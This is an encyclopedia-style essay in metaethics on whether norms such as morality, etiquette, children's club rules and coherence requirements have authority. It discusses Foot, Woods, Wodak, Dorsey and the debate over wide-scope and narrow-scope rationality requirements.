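# Formal and Robust Normativity: Whether Any Norm Has Authority Without a Substantive Source

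## What it means for a rule to have authority

Formal normativity and robust normativity are two kinds of standing that philosophers ascribe to rules and standards. The rules of chess forbid moving a pawn three squares at once. Morality forbids driving drunk, because a drunk driver endangers other people. A person can break either rule, but almost everyone takes the drunk driver's failure to be serious in a way that the chess player's is not. Howard and Laskowski (2023) start from this pair of cases but reject the usual diagnosis, which is that the reasons not to drive drunk have a special kind of normativity that chess reasons lack. The debate belongs to metaethics, which studies what moral and other norms are rather than which ones to follow. The central question is whether any norm has this special standing. If some norm does, the next question is whether its form could supply that standing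 or whether it needs a substantive source, such as value, desire or irreducible facts about reasons.

A standard is formally normative if things can conform to it or fail to. Recipes, dress codes and criminal statutes all qualify, and so do standards that nobody has adopted. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Authoritative Normativity*, think of norms as abstract objects, so that there is a norm of winking every thirty seconds for the next week and also a norm of not winking at all. A single game can have more than one standard. McPherson (2017), in *Explaining Practical Normativity*, points out that a chess player can make an illegal move or a legal move that loses, and each is a mistake relative to chess.

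A norm is robustly normative, or has authority, if it bears on what a person really should do, think or feel. Baker, in *The Varieties of Normativity*, uses the idea of error to contrast such norms with merely formal ones. Someone who ignores the standards of beauty at the Miss America pageant need not be making any mistake, whereas someone who ignores morality or good reasoning arguably is. Baker also warns that such descriptions evoke the distinction without defining it, because "mistake" is a normative word, "really" only adds emphasis, and "normative force" is a metaphor. The role of an authoritative ought in deliberation makes the idea somewhat clearer. When considerations conflict, a person asks what to do, and McPherson identifies the authoritative ought as the one whose function is to settle that question. If an act is impolite but the person ought, in this sense, to do it, then not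 doing it is a mistake without qualification.

Authority in this sense belongs to norms, not people. Legal and political philosophers such as Joseph Raz ask instead when one person has the standing to direct another, as a police officer directs a driver to pull over. The officer's order is formally normative as soon as it is given, because it sets a standard that the driver can meet or fail to meet, but this doesn't settle whether the driver robustly ought to obey. A norm could also have authority even if nobody issued it. If people ought to believe what their evidence supports, for example, that is not because someone commanded it.

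### Reasons, weights and categorical rules

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude. It differs from a motivating reason, which explains why a person acted, whether or not anything counted in favour of the act. If eating walnuts will kill you, most philosophers call that fact a reason not to eat them. Derek Parfit, whose *On What Matters* (2011) shaped much of the recent debate, instead used "reason" for what the fact gives you. John Broome's paper *Giving reasons and given reasons* explains this difference. Questions about authority arise on either usage.

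When reasons conflict, they have to be weighed. In Baker's example, getting more work done is a reason to keep working and the pleasure of a nap is a reason to stop, and what one should do depends on which counts for more. Other considerations cancel a reason instead of outweighing it. A promise to meet a friend is a reason to go, but that reason disappears if the friend releases you from the promise. On the standard picture, the balance of reasons explains what a person ought to do. But the option that reasons most favour is not always required. Throwing oneself on a live grenade to save others may be the morally best option, and the one best supported by moral reasons, without being a duty.

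Authority cannot just be the presence of reasons, because merely formal standards have reasons of their own. In chess, a threat to the queen is a reason to move her, and pageant judges weigh considerations against each other before ranking the contestants. McPherson and Plunkett add that one could speak of "mafia reasons", the considerations that bear on what a person ought to do by the mafia's code. These are probably not reasons in the relevant sense, but the relevant sense is then the authoritative one, so the appeal to reasons presupposes the distinction it was meant to explain.

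A rule can be categorical, in Immanuel Kant's sense, without having authority, so authority cannot consist in being categorical. A categorical imperative applies whatever a person wants, while a hypothetical imperative, which has the form "if you want this, do that", applies only to people who have the desire. Moral rules seem categorical, but Philippa Foot pointed out that rules of etiquette are categorical in the same way.

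Baker and McPherson describe chess differently, but their descriptions are compatible. Baker counts its rules as categorical, since an illegal move stays illegal whether or not the player cares. McPherson contrasts chess with etiquette because a person who declines to play chess does nothing wrong by sliding a knight diagonally across the board, while nobody can opt out of politeness by choosing to be rude. A player can't escape the rules of chess by ceasing to care about them, but can escape them by leaving the game. Etiquette can't be escaped in either way, but this doesn't give it the authority that people attribute to morality. It is also unclear whether authority requires categorical form, since on some theories in the tradition of David Hume the fundamental authoritative norms are all hypothetical.

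### A shifting vocabulary

Philosophers use the terms for this distinction inconsistently, and those who seem to disagree are sometimes using one word for two things. Finlay (2017) speculates in *Defining Normativity* that "normative" first meant relating to any norm, as its etymology suggests. On his account, moral philosophers then narrowed it to the judgments that interested them, and from the late 1970s they began to use "normativity" for whatever special property those judgments were about. "Normativity" was supposed to isolate authority, but it thus acquired the same ambiguity as "ought" and "good".

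David Copp drew a more elaborate distinction in a 2004 paper. Its Polish translation, *Naturalizm moralny i trzy stopnie normatywności* (Copp 2009), separates three grades of normativity. Morality shares the generic grade with etiquette, prudence and aesthetics. Calling it rude to talk loudly during a concert, for example, evaluates the talking. The motivational grade adds a link to the will, so that a rational person who accepts a moral judgment takes it into account when deciding what to do. At the authoritative grade, there are reasons to do what morality requires even when a person is unaware of them, and a rational person who understood this would not treat "should I be moral?" as a genuine question. Copp holds that morality has the generic grade, and that moral properties could still be natural ones even if no account in terms of natural facts could capture the stronger grades.

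The paired terms "formal" and "robust" come from McPherson's *Against Quietist Normative Realism* (2010, in print 2011). Also in 2011, Parfit distinguished a "rule-implying" sense of "normative" from a "reason-implying" one. McPherson later preferred Copp's term "generic" to "formal", and in more recent work he and Plunkett write of generic and authoritative normativity. Broome calls the robust kind "true" normativity.

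In *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, Kiesewetter (2012) uses one of Parfit's examples to show a difficulty with Parfit's terms. You falsely believe that you can survive a poisonous snake only by running away, when in fact you can survive only by standing still. Parfit held that you rationally ought to run, although you have no reason to run and a decisive reason not to. If normativity requires reasons, this rational ought is not normative, yet people who lack some of the facts have to decide by an ought of this kind, one fitted to their beliefs or their evidence. Parfit sometimes widened the account to include "apparent reasons", those you would have if your beliefs were true, but he also denied that merely apparent reasons have any normative force. The labels "reason-implying" and "rule-implying" therefore do not settle by themselves which kind of norm the norms of rationality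 are.

Some philosophers use "formal" more narrowly, only for coherence requirements, which concern how a person's attitudes fit together, whatever those attitudes are about. Baker calls these requirements "procedural" and contrasts them with "substantive" ones. Instrumental rationality, for example, requires no particular aim, only a fit between aims and means, while morality requires keeping promises and not murdering. The rules of chess are not formal in this narrow sense, since they concern particular moves, but they are a standard example of formal normativity in the broad sense. Coherence requirements are also formally normative in the broad sense, but whether they have authority is still an open question.

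### Why the word "ought" does not mark authority

The most influential account of the meaning of "ought", by the linguist Angelika Kratzer, gives a reason to doubt that the word picks out authority by itself, even though people use it to ask for guidance. On her account, the context of a conversation supplies a modal base, which is the set of possibilities that the speakers treat as live, and an ordering source, which ranks those possibilities. Simplifying a little, "it ought to be that *p*" is true when *p* holds in all the highest-ranked live possibilities.

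McPherson and Plunkett describe a chess player, Sarasdat, whose tournament hall has just caught fire. Someone following the game online remarks that she ought to sacrifice her bishop, because she can then force checkmate. In some of the possibilities open to her she plays on, and in others she leaves. If we rank these possibilities by success at chess, and every winning line begins with the sacrifice, then she sacrifices the bishop in all the top-ranked ones, and the remark is literally true. If we rank the same possibilities by her safety, she leaves calmly in all the best ones, so "Sarasdat ought to leave" is also true. The two sentences do not contradict each other, because each is relative to its own ranking. "Ought" contributes the same meaning to both, though plausibly only the advice to leave has authority.

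Kratzer's account allows for a ranking that matches what people robustly ought to do, but it does not identify that ranking or explain what is special about it. Saying "really and truly ought" or "ought simpliciter", meaning an ought that belongs to no particular standard, does not help much either. Emphasizing a word like "flat" can direct a listener to a privileged standard at the end of the scale, perfect flatness, but McPherson and Plunkett find it implausible that "ought" works this way. Adding "all things considered" is no more helpful, since someone can consider every fact, including the fire, and still ask only what would best help them win at chess.

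Finlay suggests, more radically, that a robust judgment and a merely formal one may describe the same kind of fact. The difference would lie in the person judging, who in the robust case wants the end in question or accepts the rule as a guide. A committed mafioso's judgments about family obligation would then be as robust as anyone's moral judgments. This view neatly explains why robust and formal judgments share a vocabulary. But it also means that a norm has no authority independent of who is judging by it, and many people who ask about authority are asking about that independent kind.

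### The dilemma about sources

If a norm's form is enough to give it authority, then every arbitrary rule has authority, including the winking rule and its opposite. Perhaps only a special form gives authority, but McPherson argues that a rival standard can seemingly copy any structural feature. He imagines a game called schmess, which is chess except that knights may move diagonally, and a standard of "schmeasons", by which people have schmeason to do whatever increases suffering. Like the standard of reasons, the schmeasons standard can be met or broken, and people can be wrong about what it requires. Treating a schmeason as a reason is a mistake by the standard of reasons, but that doesn't show that reasons have authority, just as nobody concludes that chess has authority because playing a schmess move is a mistake by the standard of chess. A formal source of authority would have to be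 a feature that no rival standard could share. Some philosophers, most prominently Christine Korsgaard, think that the conditions of being an agent at all provide one.

If authority needs a substantive source, one can ask what gives that source its authority. T. M. Scanlon used this question to challenge the view that reasons rest on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. He asked why a desire should have more authority because its object is another desire. An appeal to value faces the same challenge, since a bridge hand can be good without anything of authoritative value being at stake.

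Placing facts about reasons outside the natural world that science studies also doesn't explain their authority. McPherson and Plunkett observe that if numbers exist as abstract objects, facts about them may lie outside the natural world too, yet the existence of the number two doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything. A defender could instead take authority as basic and explain it no further. This is not illegitimate, since almost every theory takes something as basic. But McPherson holds that such a posit explains something only if we have a substantial grasp of what it is and it does significant explanatory work. Calling a norm authoritative without saying more meets neither condition.

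If neither answer works, there may be no authority to explain. The idea of authority could be clear but apply to nothing, like the idea of a largest prime. This is roughly the position of an error theorist about robust norms. Or the idea itself might be confused, in which case the claim that morality has authority would be neither true nor false.

The dilemma is more pressing for some norms than for others. To judge this, one has to ask what a norm demands, what its defenders say gives it authority, and which premise their argument depends on. These questions are easy to answer for the rule against drunk driving. It demands that people who have been drinking not drive, and its defenders point to the danger to others. Their argument depends on the premise that other people's safety gives every driver a reason to comply, whatever that driver wants. That premise cannot be derived from the rule's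 form. The corresponding premise is much less clear for the norms of rationality, because they seem to demand only that a person's attitudes fit together, and no particular value or desire obviously underlies that demand.

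## Etiquette and the rules of a children's club

The norms of rationality are easier to judge alongside a rule that plainly has no authority. McPherson and Plunkett's example is a treehouse club run by Lyra, who is seven. One of her rules is that everyone in the treehouse must wear a hat at all times. If you put your bare head through the door to say that dinner is ready, you have broken the rule, even if you don't care about it. The rule is categorical in form because it applies whether or not you want to please Lyra. Yet hardly anyone would say that you really ought to have gone back for a hat.

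You might still have some reason to wear a hat, since Lyra may be upset if you don't or delighted if you do. But then the reason comes from her feelings, which would give you an equally good reason to take your hat off if her rule banned hats. If she is away at school and will never find out, you still break the rule by looking in without a hat, but it is hard to find a reason not to.

### Foot's argument from etiquette

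Philippa Foot used etiquette to raise the same problem for morality in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). She challenged the assumption, shared even by Kant's critics, that moral judgments cannot be hypothetical imperatives.

Foot begins with two uses of "should". Suppose you tell a traveller that he should take a certain train because you think he is going home. If he turns out to be going somewhere else, you have to take the advice back. But you do not have to withdraw a moral judgment, such as that a man should keep his word, when you learn that keeping it serves none of his interests or desires. Foot accepts this contrast but argues that it cannot establish the special dignity and necessity that Kant and his followers ascribed to moral judgments, because etiquette shows the same usage. An invitation written in the third person should get an answer in the third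 person, and this rule applies even to people who think it is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not say "Sorry, I was mistaken" on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and cares nothing about his reputation there.

Defenders of Kant would not call these rules categorical imperatives, so they must mean something more by "categorical imperative". Foot suggests they mean that moral considerations necessarily give everyone a reason to act, whereas considerations of etiquette have no "automatic reason-giving force". This claim needs defending, and she finds that people repeat it more often than they explain it.

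One defence is that ignoring morality is irrational. Foot replies that someone who sees no reason to obey moral rules "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". An amoral man may agree that his conduct is immoral, but he never accepted the rule he is breaking. He can also consistently want other people not to do to him what he plans to do to them. On Foot's account, people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, and immoral people need not do that.

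Another defence is that morality is inescapable, or that people simply have to do what it demands. In one sense this is true, since an immoral act stays immoral however little the agent cares, but a rude act stays rude in the same way. Foot finds no stronger sense in which it is true. A man has to go along if strong men are pulling him, but moral judgments apply only where there is no such compulsion. Someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed or suffer for it, but morality is meant to bind people even when they face no penalty. A nurse has to make her rounds because she accepts her role, which she could give up. Foot suspects that talk of morality's binding force only reflects how people feel after a strict moral upbringing. People can feel as if they are falling without believing that they are moving downward, and they can likewise feel bound by morality when they are not bound in any special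 sense.

Foot concludes that moral judgments have no better claim to be categorical imperatives than judgments about etiquette, but she denies that this would destroy morality. Someone who wants other people to do well has a reason to help them, and someone who loves truth and liberty has a reason to act justly. Foot remarks that the people of Leningrad did not panic at the thought that only the contingent loyalty of their fellow citizens stood between them and the German army during the siege. She suggests that moral people could think of themselves as volunteers who have joined together to fight injustice and oppression. Unlike correct table settings, liberty and justice inspire this kind of devotion.

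Foot's examples show that rules can be categorical in form without having authority. They do not show that morality lacks authority, because two sets of rules can share a form and differ in other ways. Perhaps the suffering of others gives everyone a reason to prevent it. Morality would then owe its authority to its content, and comparing how people use "should" would not reveal this. Foot relies on her view that irrational people are those who frustrate their own ends to rule this out. A philosopher who thinks that anyone indifferent to another person's agony is failing to respond to a reason will reject that view. Foot later gave up the position of the 1972 paper.

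She also assumes that etiquette does not give reasons by itself, which lets her use it to challenge morality's authority. That assumption is open to question too.

### Standards in force

Jack Woods thinks that philosophers have been unfair to etiquette. *The Authority of Formality* (Woods 2018) begins with the kind of argument that McPherson made with schmess, the variant of chess. Let schmorality be a standard that covers the same acts as morality but gives slightly different verdicts. People mind violating morality but not schmorality, so morality appears to have something special. But one can invent schmetiquette in the same way, and people mind being rude but don't mind violating schmetiquette. The argument therefore sets both morality and etiquette apart from arbitrary inventions, rather than setting morality apart from etiquette as intended.

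Woods therefore distinguishes three kinds of standard. Mere standards of correctness, such as schmetiquette and schmorality, are ones that people can meet or miss but do not take seriously. Formal standards, such as etiquette, the law and the rules of pool, are ones that people take seriously but that do not provide reasons by themselves. Substantive standards, which may include morality, are ones that people take seriously and that do provide reasons by themselves. Woods's "formal" is narrower than the usual sense, in which schmetiquette is formally normative too. The alternative label "in force" avoids this ambiguity.

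For Woods, a standard is substantive only if the fact that it requires an act fully explains why there is a reason to do it. It is not enough for the requirement to imply a reason. Suppose we define a set of norms as requiring whatever people have non-instrumental reason to do. Whenever these norms require an act, there is a reason to do it, but the norms do not explain that reason, because we defined them to match the reasons people already had.

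Woods uses an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to explain what it is for a standard to be in force. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart distinguished two points of view on a group's rules. An observer who notes the rules without accepting them takes the external point of view, while members who use the rules to guide their own conduct and criticize each other take the internal one. For Woods, a standard is in force when a social group takes the internal point of view towards it, which means that the group treats violators as liable to sanction and takes that liability seriously. Sanctions range from prison to the embarrassment of having your rudeness pointed out. Norms that govern a particular activity, such as the rules of chess, are in force only for people engaged in it.

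Whether a standard is in force affects how people can answer criticism. If you object to an illegal chess move and the players reply that they are playing checkers with chess pieces, they have defended themselves completely. You have an equally good defence if an eccentric uncle scolds you for wearing trousers to dinner, since wearing them is the custom. When a standard is in force, even an excellent reason for violating it is not a defence of this kind. A witness who lies in court to convict a dangerous criminal may have done what the balance of reasons favoured, but if punished, can't complain that no law was broken.

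This gives a sensible result for the treehouse. If Lyra and her friends scold each other for bare heads and mind being scolded, the hat rule is in force for them. You also broke the rule, since it covers everyone in the treehouse, but you don't belong to the group that takes it seriously. You can therefore reasonably reply "I'm not in your club", while a member who forgot her hat can't.

Someone can be liable to a sanction without deserving it. A person who innocently wanders across a police line, for example, is liable to prosecution but does not deserve it. Woods uses this distinction to answer a referee's objection about Rosa Parks, the Black woman who refused in 1955 to give up her seat to a white passenger on a segregated bus in Alabama. The objection is that if standards in force create obligations, Parks had an obligation to comply with segregation and was open to criticism for refusing.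 Woods accepts this consequence as "a feature, not a bug". Parks was liable to criticism under norms that were presumably in force, but she had overwhelming reason to break them and did not deserve criticism. Anyone who criticized her was doing something seriously immoral.

The answer is plausible but incomplete. Describing segregation without the obligations it imposed would leave out what Parks defied, but a person can have overwhelming reason to break a rule and still have a slight reason to follow it. Whether Parks had even a slight reason to comply depends on how standards in force create reasons.

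Woods's explanation has two steps. First, when a standard is in force, the community has a reason to obey it because it is the community's own standard. Woods calls this a respect-based reason and leaves open what grounds it. If reasons come from desires, the community has this reason because a standard's being in force partly consists in the community wanting to avoid liability to its sanctions. If reasons come from value, membership in the community might make it valuable to uphold its norms. Second, Woods uses an instrumental principle that if you have a reason to do something, you have a correspondingly strong reason to take any necessary means to it. So if you have a reason to obey etiquette, and etiquette requires you to answer an invitation, you have a reason to answer it.

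The weight of this reason depends on how strong your reason to respect etiquette is and on how rude it would be not to answer. It need not match etiquette's verdict. For example, etiquette might decisively forbid a practical joke on a friend, while the real reason against the joke is weak because there is little reason to respect etiquette. The reason also applies even if nobody notices the rudeness. If everyone mistakes your rude remark for a polite one, you are still liable to criticism for it, and the community wants to avoid that liability.

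These are reasons for the community, and Woods grants that only individuals who stand in the right relation to the standard share them. On a desire-based theory, Parks therefore had a reason to comply only if she wanted to avoid liability under segregation. On a value-based theory, she had one only if her membership in the community made upholding segregation valuable, which is hard to believe. Woods cites Samuel Scheffler's value-based account of membership as a model. Scheffler denies that immoral demands give members any reason to act, though Woods thinks the account could drop this restriction. So Woods can say that Parks had an obligation under the norms in force without saying that she had any reason to fulfil it.

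But this also shows that the account does not derive authority from form. A rule that requires hats and a rule that bans them have the same form, and the one in force is whichever the club accepts. Even the club's acceptance gives a member a reason to act only in combination with general reasons based on desire or value. Woods assumes these general reasons from the start, with a brief separate argument that ordinary deliberation presupposes them. Woods also acknowledges that what etiquette requires explains a reason to act only together with a reason to do as etiquette requires.

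Foot's resigning club member shows how much depends on these general reasons. He belongs to the club until tomorrow, so the smoking-room rule is in force for him and the secretary can rightly tell him that he broke it. If reasons depend on desires, and he does not mind the rebuke, he has no reason to comply, as Foot thought. If reasons depend on value, he may have one, but it comes from the value of upholding the club's norms. Woods adds to Foot's account an explanation of why the secretary's rebuke makes sense when one based on schmetiquette would not.

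Woods ends with a challenge to those who think morality is substantive. Morality is in force, so there are respect-based reasons to be moral. People also have general reasons to act in ways we would call moral, such as sympathy and the benefits of cooperation. Woods asks what is left for morality to explain by itself. If nothing is left, morality lacks authority in the strict sense, but the general reasons still need that authority. The fact that a community takes etiquette seriously doesn't explain why a desire or a value should settle what to do.

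### Etiquette as a fiction

In *Mere formalities* (2018), Daniel Wodak tries to explain the contrast between morality and etiquette by asking what people mean when they say that etiquette is "not really normative". He argues that philosophers usually assume a "Hamburger Model", in which the status that all standards share is a plain hamburger and the authority that only some have is the cheese. The sceptic then asks what this authority is. There seem to be merely formal versions of anything one might propose, whether an ought, a reason or a value.

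Wodak prefers a "Fake Ducks Model". J. L. Austin observed that to know what someone means by "a real duck" you need to know what they want to rule out, such as a decoy. We understand ducks first and fake ducks as imitations of them, so nobody explains what a duck is by starting with a fake duck and adding something. Wodak suggests that we likewise understand real reasons first and reasons of etiquette as imitations. On this model, etiquette is not really normative, in roughly the same way that Sherlock Holmes is not really a detective.

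David Enoch had already made a similar comparison about law. He held that "legal" in "legal reason" works like "imaginary" in "imaginary friend", and not like "strong" in "strong reason", since a strong reason is always a reason. An imaginary friend is not a friend, and likewise the existence of a legal reason to do something does not imply that there is a reason to do it. Enoch traced this view back at least to Hart's *Essays on Bentham* (1982).

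Another view is that legal reasons and reasons of etiquette are real but weak. Wodak objects that people would then have some reason to obey Jim Crow laws or the Mafia's code of silence. He also describes a pimp, Kevin, who beat a woman with a pool cue because the "rules of the game" required him to punish disobedience. Kevin knew that beating her was immoral. Wodak wants to say that Kevin made a mistake by putting those rules ahead of morality, and it is implausible that the rules gave him even a slight reason to beat her.

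Wodak explains the imitation by describing children who treat tree stumps in the woods as bears. They point, scream and run away. They accept that the stumps are bears without believing it, and accepting it can move them to act much as a belief would. Then the game develops rules, so that they "must" capture bears by tying ropes around them and "should" keep away from untied ones. In some contexts they will say that they have to capture the bears but don't *really* have to. Wodak points out that the bears are not essential, because the children could take the same attitude to a game in which they simply have to capture stumps. His thesis, fictionalism, is that for some standards like etiquette, treating the standard as a mere formality means taking this kind of attitude towards it. A dinner guest can accept that the fork must go on the left, and put it there, without believing that it really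 must.

Fictionalism also allows moral reasons and reasons of etiquette to conflict even if only the moral ones are real. People often compare real things with fictional ones, as when they say that Holmes is a better detective than the local sheriff. But for some purposes only real things count. If someone asks you to bring a heavy turkey to Thanksgiving dinner, a drawing of a one-ton turkey will not do, because only real turkeys have any weight. Similarly, when you are deciding what to do, real reasons defeat fictional ones by default. Wodak aims only to show that the idea of authority makes sense, since people who build normative fictions must already have an idea of what they are imitating. He does not argue that moral reasons are the real ones.

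One objection is that good manners do not feel like make-believe. Readers of Harry Potter know they are engaging with a fiction, but dinner guests do not seem to. Wodak gives two explanations. First, people often have real moral reasons to be polite, which may make it hard to notice where belief ends and acceptance begins. Similarly, a reader of José Saramago's *The History of the Siege of Lisbon* both accepts and believes that the Portuguese besieged the city, because they really did. Second, people are rarely in situations where etiquette does not apply, whereas a play ends and the audience can notice the change in its own attitude.

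McPherson and Plunkett raise two worries about this strategy. One is that it fits awkwardly with Kratzer's account of "ought". On that account, the online spectator's remark about Sarasdat's bishop is literally true, and the spectator need not pretend that chess has authority over a player in a burning building. Wodak could reply that his thesis is about people's attitudes, not the meaning of "ought". McPherson and Plunkett doubt that this is enough, because the evidence for Kratzer's account also suggests that people switch between standards without pretending anything.

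The treehouse illustrates this worry. A visitor who claps a hand to their bare head and begs Lyra's forgiveness is probably playing along, but one who merely explains the hat rule to another adult isn't. Wodak can compare this second visitor to a critic who reports that Holmes lives in London in the stories, and some philosophers of law do interpret detached statements about legal duties this way. But one doesn't obviously need to treat a rule as a fiction to report what it requires, any more than one needs to treat a recipe as a fiction to report its instructions. Hart's external observer seems able to report what a rule requires without acceptance or pretence.

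The other worry is that fictionalism may extend to morality and prudence. People can still ask what to do when the two conflict, so moral and prudential requirements seem distinct from authoritative ones. If all thought about non-authoritative norms involves fiction, then so does thought about the normativity of morality and prudence, which is far more controversial than fictionalism about the rules of a treehouse. Wodak's official thesis is narrower, covering only some standards and only people who take them to be mere formalities, so someone who thinks morality has authority need not regard it as a fiction. But the difficulty remains for someone who is undecided, who can firmly believe that morality requires them to keep a promise while still wondering whether morality has authority. It is odd to suppose that they will discover whether they were pretending only when they make up their mind.

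### Reasons to do what's done

Foot and Wodak both start from the idea that etiquette does not, by itself, give people reasons. The moral philosopher Dale Dorsey rejected this idea in *Doing What's Done* (2025), an essay for the Blog of the APA. He observed that people care a great deal about whether they have answered an invitation or worn a costume to a costume party, and that they teach their children to care too. He took this to suggest that, contrary to Foot, we do have reason to do "what's done".

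Other philosophers had agreed but had explained such reasons in moral terms. Sarah Buss holds that good manners acknowledge other people's dignity, Karen Stohr holds that principles of manners are moral principles, and Laura Valentini holds that following conventions respects the agency of those we deal with. Dorsey called this approach "assimilationism" and found it strained. A foreign guest who passes a dish the wrong way does not deny the host's worth, and only a profoundly irrational host would think so. Yet it seems important for the guest to learn and follow the local customs.

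Dorsey's main example involves two concerts. Someone cheers loudly when the jazz saxophonist Sonny Rollins finishes a solo, and Rollins gratefully acknowledges it. The next night the same person cheers when the pianist Glenn Gould finishes a demanding passage in a Chopin étude, and the staff usher the person out. The person has the same attitude to both musicians, and neither could reasonably feel belittled by it. Dorsey concluded that the best explanation of the difference is that the cheering is polite at a jazz concert and rude at a classical one. On his view, conventions give reasons because they are the conventions of the social context, and these reasons need no explanation from morality or anything else.

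The example is weaker than it looks, because convention can change what an act does to other people. Cheering spoils the étude for the classical audience, who came expecting to hear it without interruption, while the jazz audience expected cheers. A moral rule against needlessly spoiling other people's evening would therefore condemn cheering at the classical concert and permit it at the jazz concert, even though the person's admiration was the same. The foreign guest is a better case for Dorsey, since breaking the convention might not disappoint or offend anyone. But then it is also less clear that the guest has a reason to conform, and Foot would have denied that there is one.

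Assimilationists also need not rely on respect. In *Must I Honor Your Convictions?* (2024), Katharina Nieswandt doubts that people have the fundamental duty to honour others' convictions that Valentini's view requires. *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity* (2025) also rejects Valentini's explanation but offers another moral one. It argues that people have weighty collective obligations, such as allocating goods fairly, and that the moral force of conventions comes from doing one's fair share. This could explain why Londoners have a duty to queue at bus stops and Romans do not, since a Londoner who pushes in is not doing their part in the local way of sharing out places. It is less obvious how a rule about passing dishes would help to discharge a weighty obligation, so this theory may not explain some of Dorsey's examples either.

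Dorsey's own view has trouble with conventions that seem to deserve no weight. Wearing a hat is what's done in Lyra's treehouse, so the visitor with dinner on the table seems to have a reason to find a hat. That may be acceptable if the reason is tiny, but racial segregation was also what was done, and Wodak's objection to weak reasons applies here too. A defender could say that only morally acceptable conventions give reasons, but then morality would help determine which conventions have authority, even if it did not supply the reasons itself.

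Dorsey's view would not make the form of a rule a source of authority either. Schmetiquette has rules of the same form as etiquette, but on his view they give nobody a reason because nobody follows them. He relied on a fact about what people do and held that it needs no further backing. Foot asked why anyone should care about that fact, and Dorsey's examples are better evidence that people do care about it than that they have reason to.

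## Intending an end and refusing the means

Maya intends to go to medical school. She believes she can't get in without taking the entrance exam and that tonight is her last chance to register. But she doesn't intend to take it. She hasn't forgotten about the exam or given up on becoming a doctor. Most people would call Maya irrational, and they could do so without knowing whether medical school is a good idea for her.

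The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) uses a case like this to separate two kinds of rationality. Substantive rationality means responding correctly to reasons, so whether Maya's plan is substantively rational depends on what she knows about her chances of success, the costs, and whether she would enjoy the work. Structural rationality means having attitudes that fit together. Maya's parents may think she would make a fine doctor while her friends think she would hate it, but they can agree that something is wrong with her combination of attitudes.

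The requirement that Maya breaks is therefore formal in the narrow sense. Her end is medical school and the means is the exam, but anyone who intends an end E, believes that a means M is necessary for E, and does not intend M has the same fault, whatever E and M are. Some other combinations of attitudes are bad only because of their content. A person who intends to go to a job interview tomorrow and also intends to wear swimming shorts then is probably making a mistake, even if each intention would be fine without the other. But you have to know something about interviews to see the mistake, and it disappears if the job is as a lifeguard.

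Philosophers usually count several other combinations as structurally irrational, such as believing both a proposition and its negation, or preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Another is akrasia, in which someone believes they ought to do something but doesn't intend to do it. Degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability are another common example.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could be in Maya's position. Finlay argued in 2009 that people cannot intend an end while refusing what they believe to be a necessary means. On this view, Maya merely wishes to be a doctor. If a genuine requirement must be one that people can break, then there is no genuine requirement against this combination. Alex Worsnip holds a milder view, that a person who intends an end must have some disposition to revise their attitudes when fully aware of the conflict. Maya could then intend to go to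 medical school as long as she avoids thinking about the exam and the plan together. If she were fully aware of the conflict and felt no pressure to change anything, it would be doubtful that she still intended to go.

### What coherence requires of Maya

Philosophers also disagree about what exactly the requirement is. They have two main versions:

- **Narrow scope:** If you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, then rationality requires you to intend M.
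- **Wide scope:** Rationality requires of you that, if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, then you intend M.

The narrow and wide versions differ in how much falls under "rationality requires". If R stands for those words, the narrow version is "(end and belief) → R(means)", and the wide version is "R[(end and belief) → means]". The wide version forbids having the end and the belief without intending the means.

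On the narrow version, Maya can comply only by intending to take the exam. If she gave up on medical school, the requirement would no longer apply to her, so she would not be complying with it. On the wide version, she can comply by intending to take the exam, by giving up on medical school, or by ceasing to believe that the exam is necessary. Dropping that belief might be unreasonable if all her evidence indicates that the exam is compulsory, but her fault would then be failing to respond to evidence.

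The two versions also support different conclusions. If the narrow version is true and Maya has the end and the belief, it follows logically that rationality requires her to intend to take the exam. Philosophers call this step detachment. The wide version allows it only with the further principle that if *p* is true, and rationality requires that if *p* then *q*, then rationality requires *q*. Most philosophers reject this principle.

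Defenders of narrow scope object that the wide version treats all ways of becoming coherent as equally rational. Suppose that Maya believes she ought to take the exam but doesn't intend to. She could reasonably form the intention because of her belief. It would be much stranger for her to drop the belief merely because she lacks the intention. Defenders of wide scope, such as John Broome, reply that separate rules govern which attitudes a person may base on which others. These rules can forbid Maya from dropping her belief on that basis, even though dropping it would make her coherent. This reply seems sufficient, since two people can end up with the same attitudes but differ in how reasonably they got there.

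### Darwall's murderer

The choice between the two versions matters more if coherence requirements have authority, so that there is always a reason to comply with them. An example from Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983) shows why. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's adaptation, Jo intends to murder Jay as violently as she can and believes that no weapon would be more violent than a cleaver, but she does not intend to use one. She is irrational in the same way as Maya.

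Darwall was responding to an argument that all of a person's reasons depend on their desires or ends. The argument starts from the claim that it is irrational not to intend what you believe to be the means to your ends. The next step is that someone who doesn't intend the means is failing to respond to a reason. Since the person would not have had this reason without the end, their reasons must depend on their ends. If this is right, Jo has a strong reason to intend to kill Jay with a cleaver, and she gave herself that reason by deciding to murder him violently.

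Darwall denied that being irrational implies failing to respond to reasons. On his view, Jo violates a requirement of coherence, but it doesn't follow that she has a reason to do anything. The problem returns if we combine the narrow version with the claim that rational requirements give reasons. The narrow version implies that rationality requires Jo to intend to use a cleaver, so she would have a reason to intend it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because a person creates a reason merely by adopting an attitude, however bad or unfounded. Broome pointed out that if believing a proposition gave you a reason to believe whatever it entails, every belief would give you a reason to hold it, since every proposition entails itself.

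The wide version seems to avoid bootstrapping. If Jo has a reason to comply with it, that is only a reason not to have the murderous end and the belief about cleavers without intending to use one. She can comply by giving up that end. But Joseph Raz argued in 2005 that the problem returns. He held that a reason to do something is also a reason to do anything that would help bring it about. Forming the intention to use a cleaver would make Jo coherent, so she would have a reason to form it.

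Kieran Setiya's 2007 version of the objection relies only on the weaker principle that a reason to do something is also a reason to take any *necessary* means to it. Suppose Jo is so obsessed that she can't give up her plan, and she can't stop believing that a cleaver is the most violent weapon. She can then become coherent only by intending to use the cleaver, so she has a reason to intend that.

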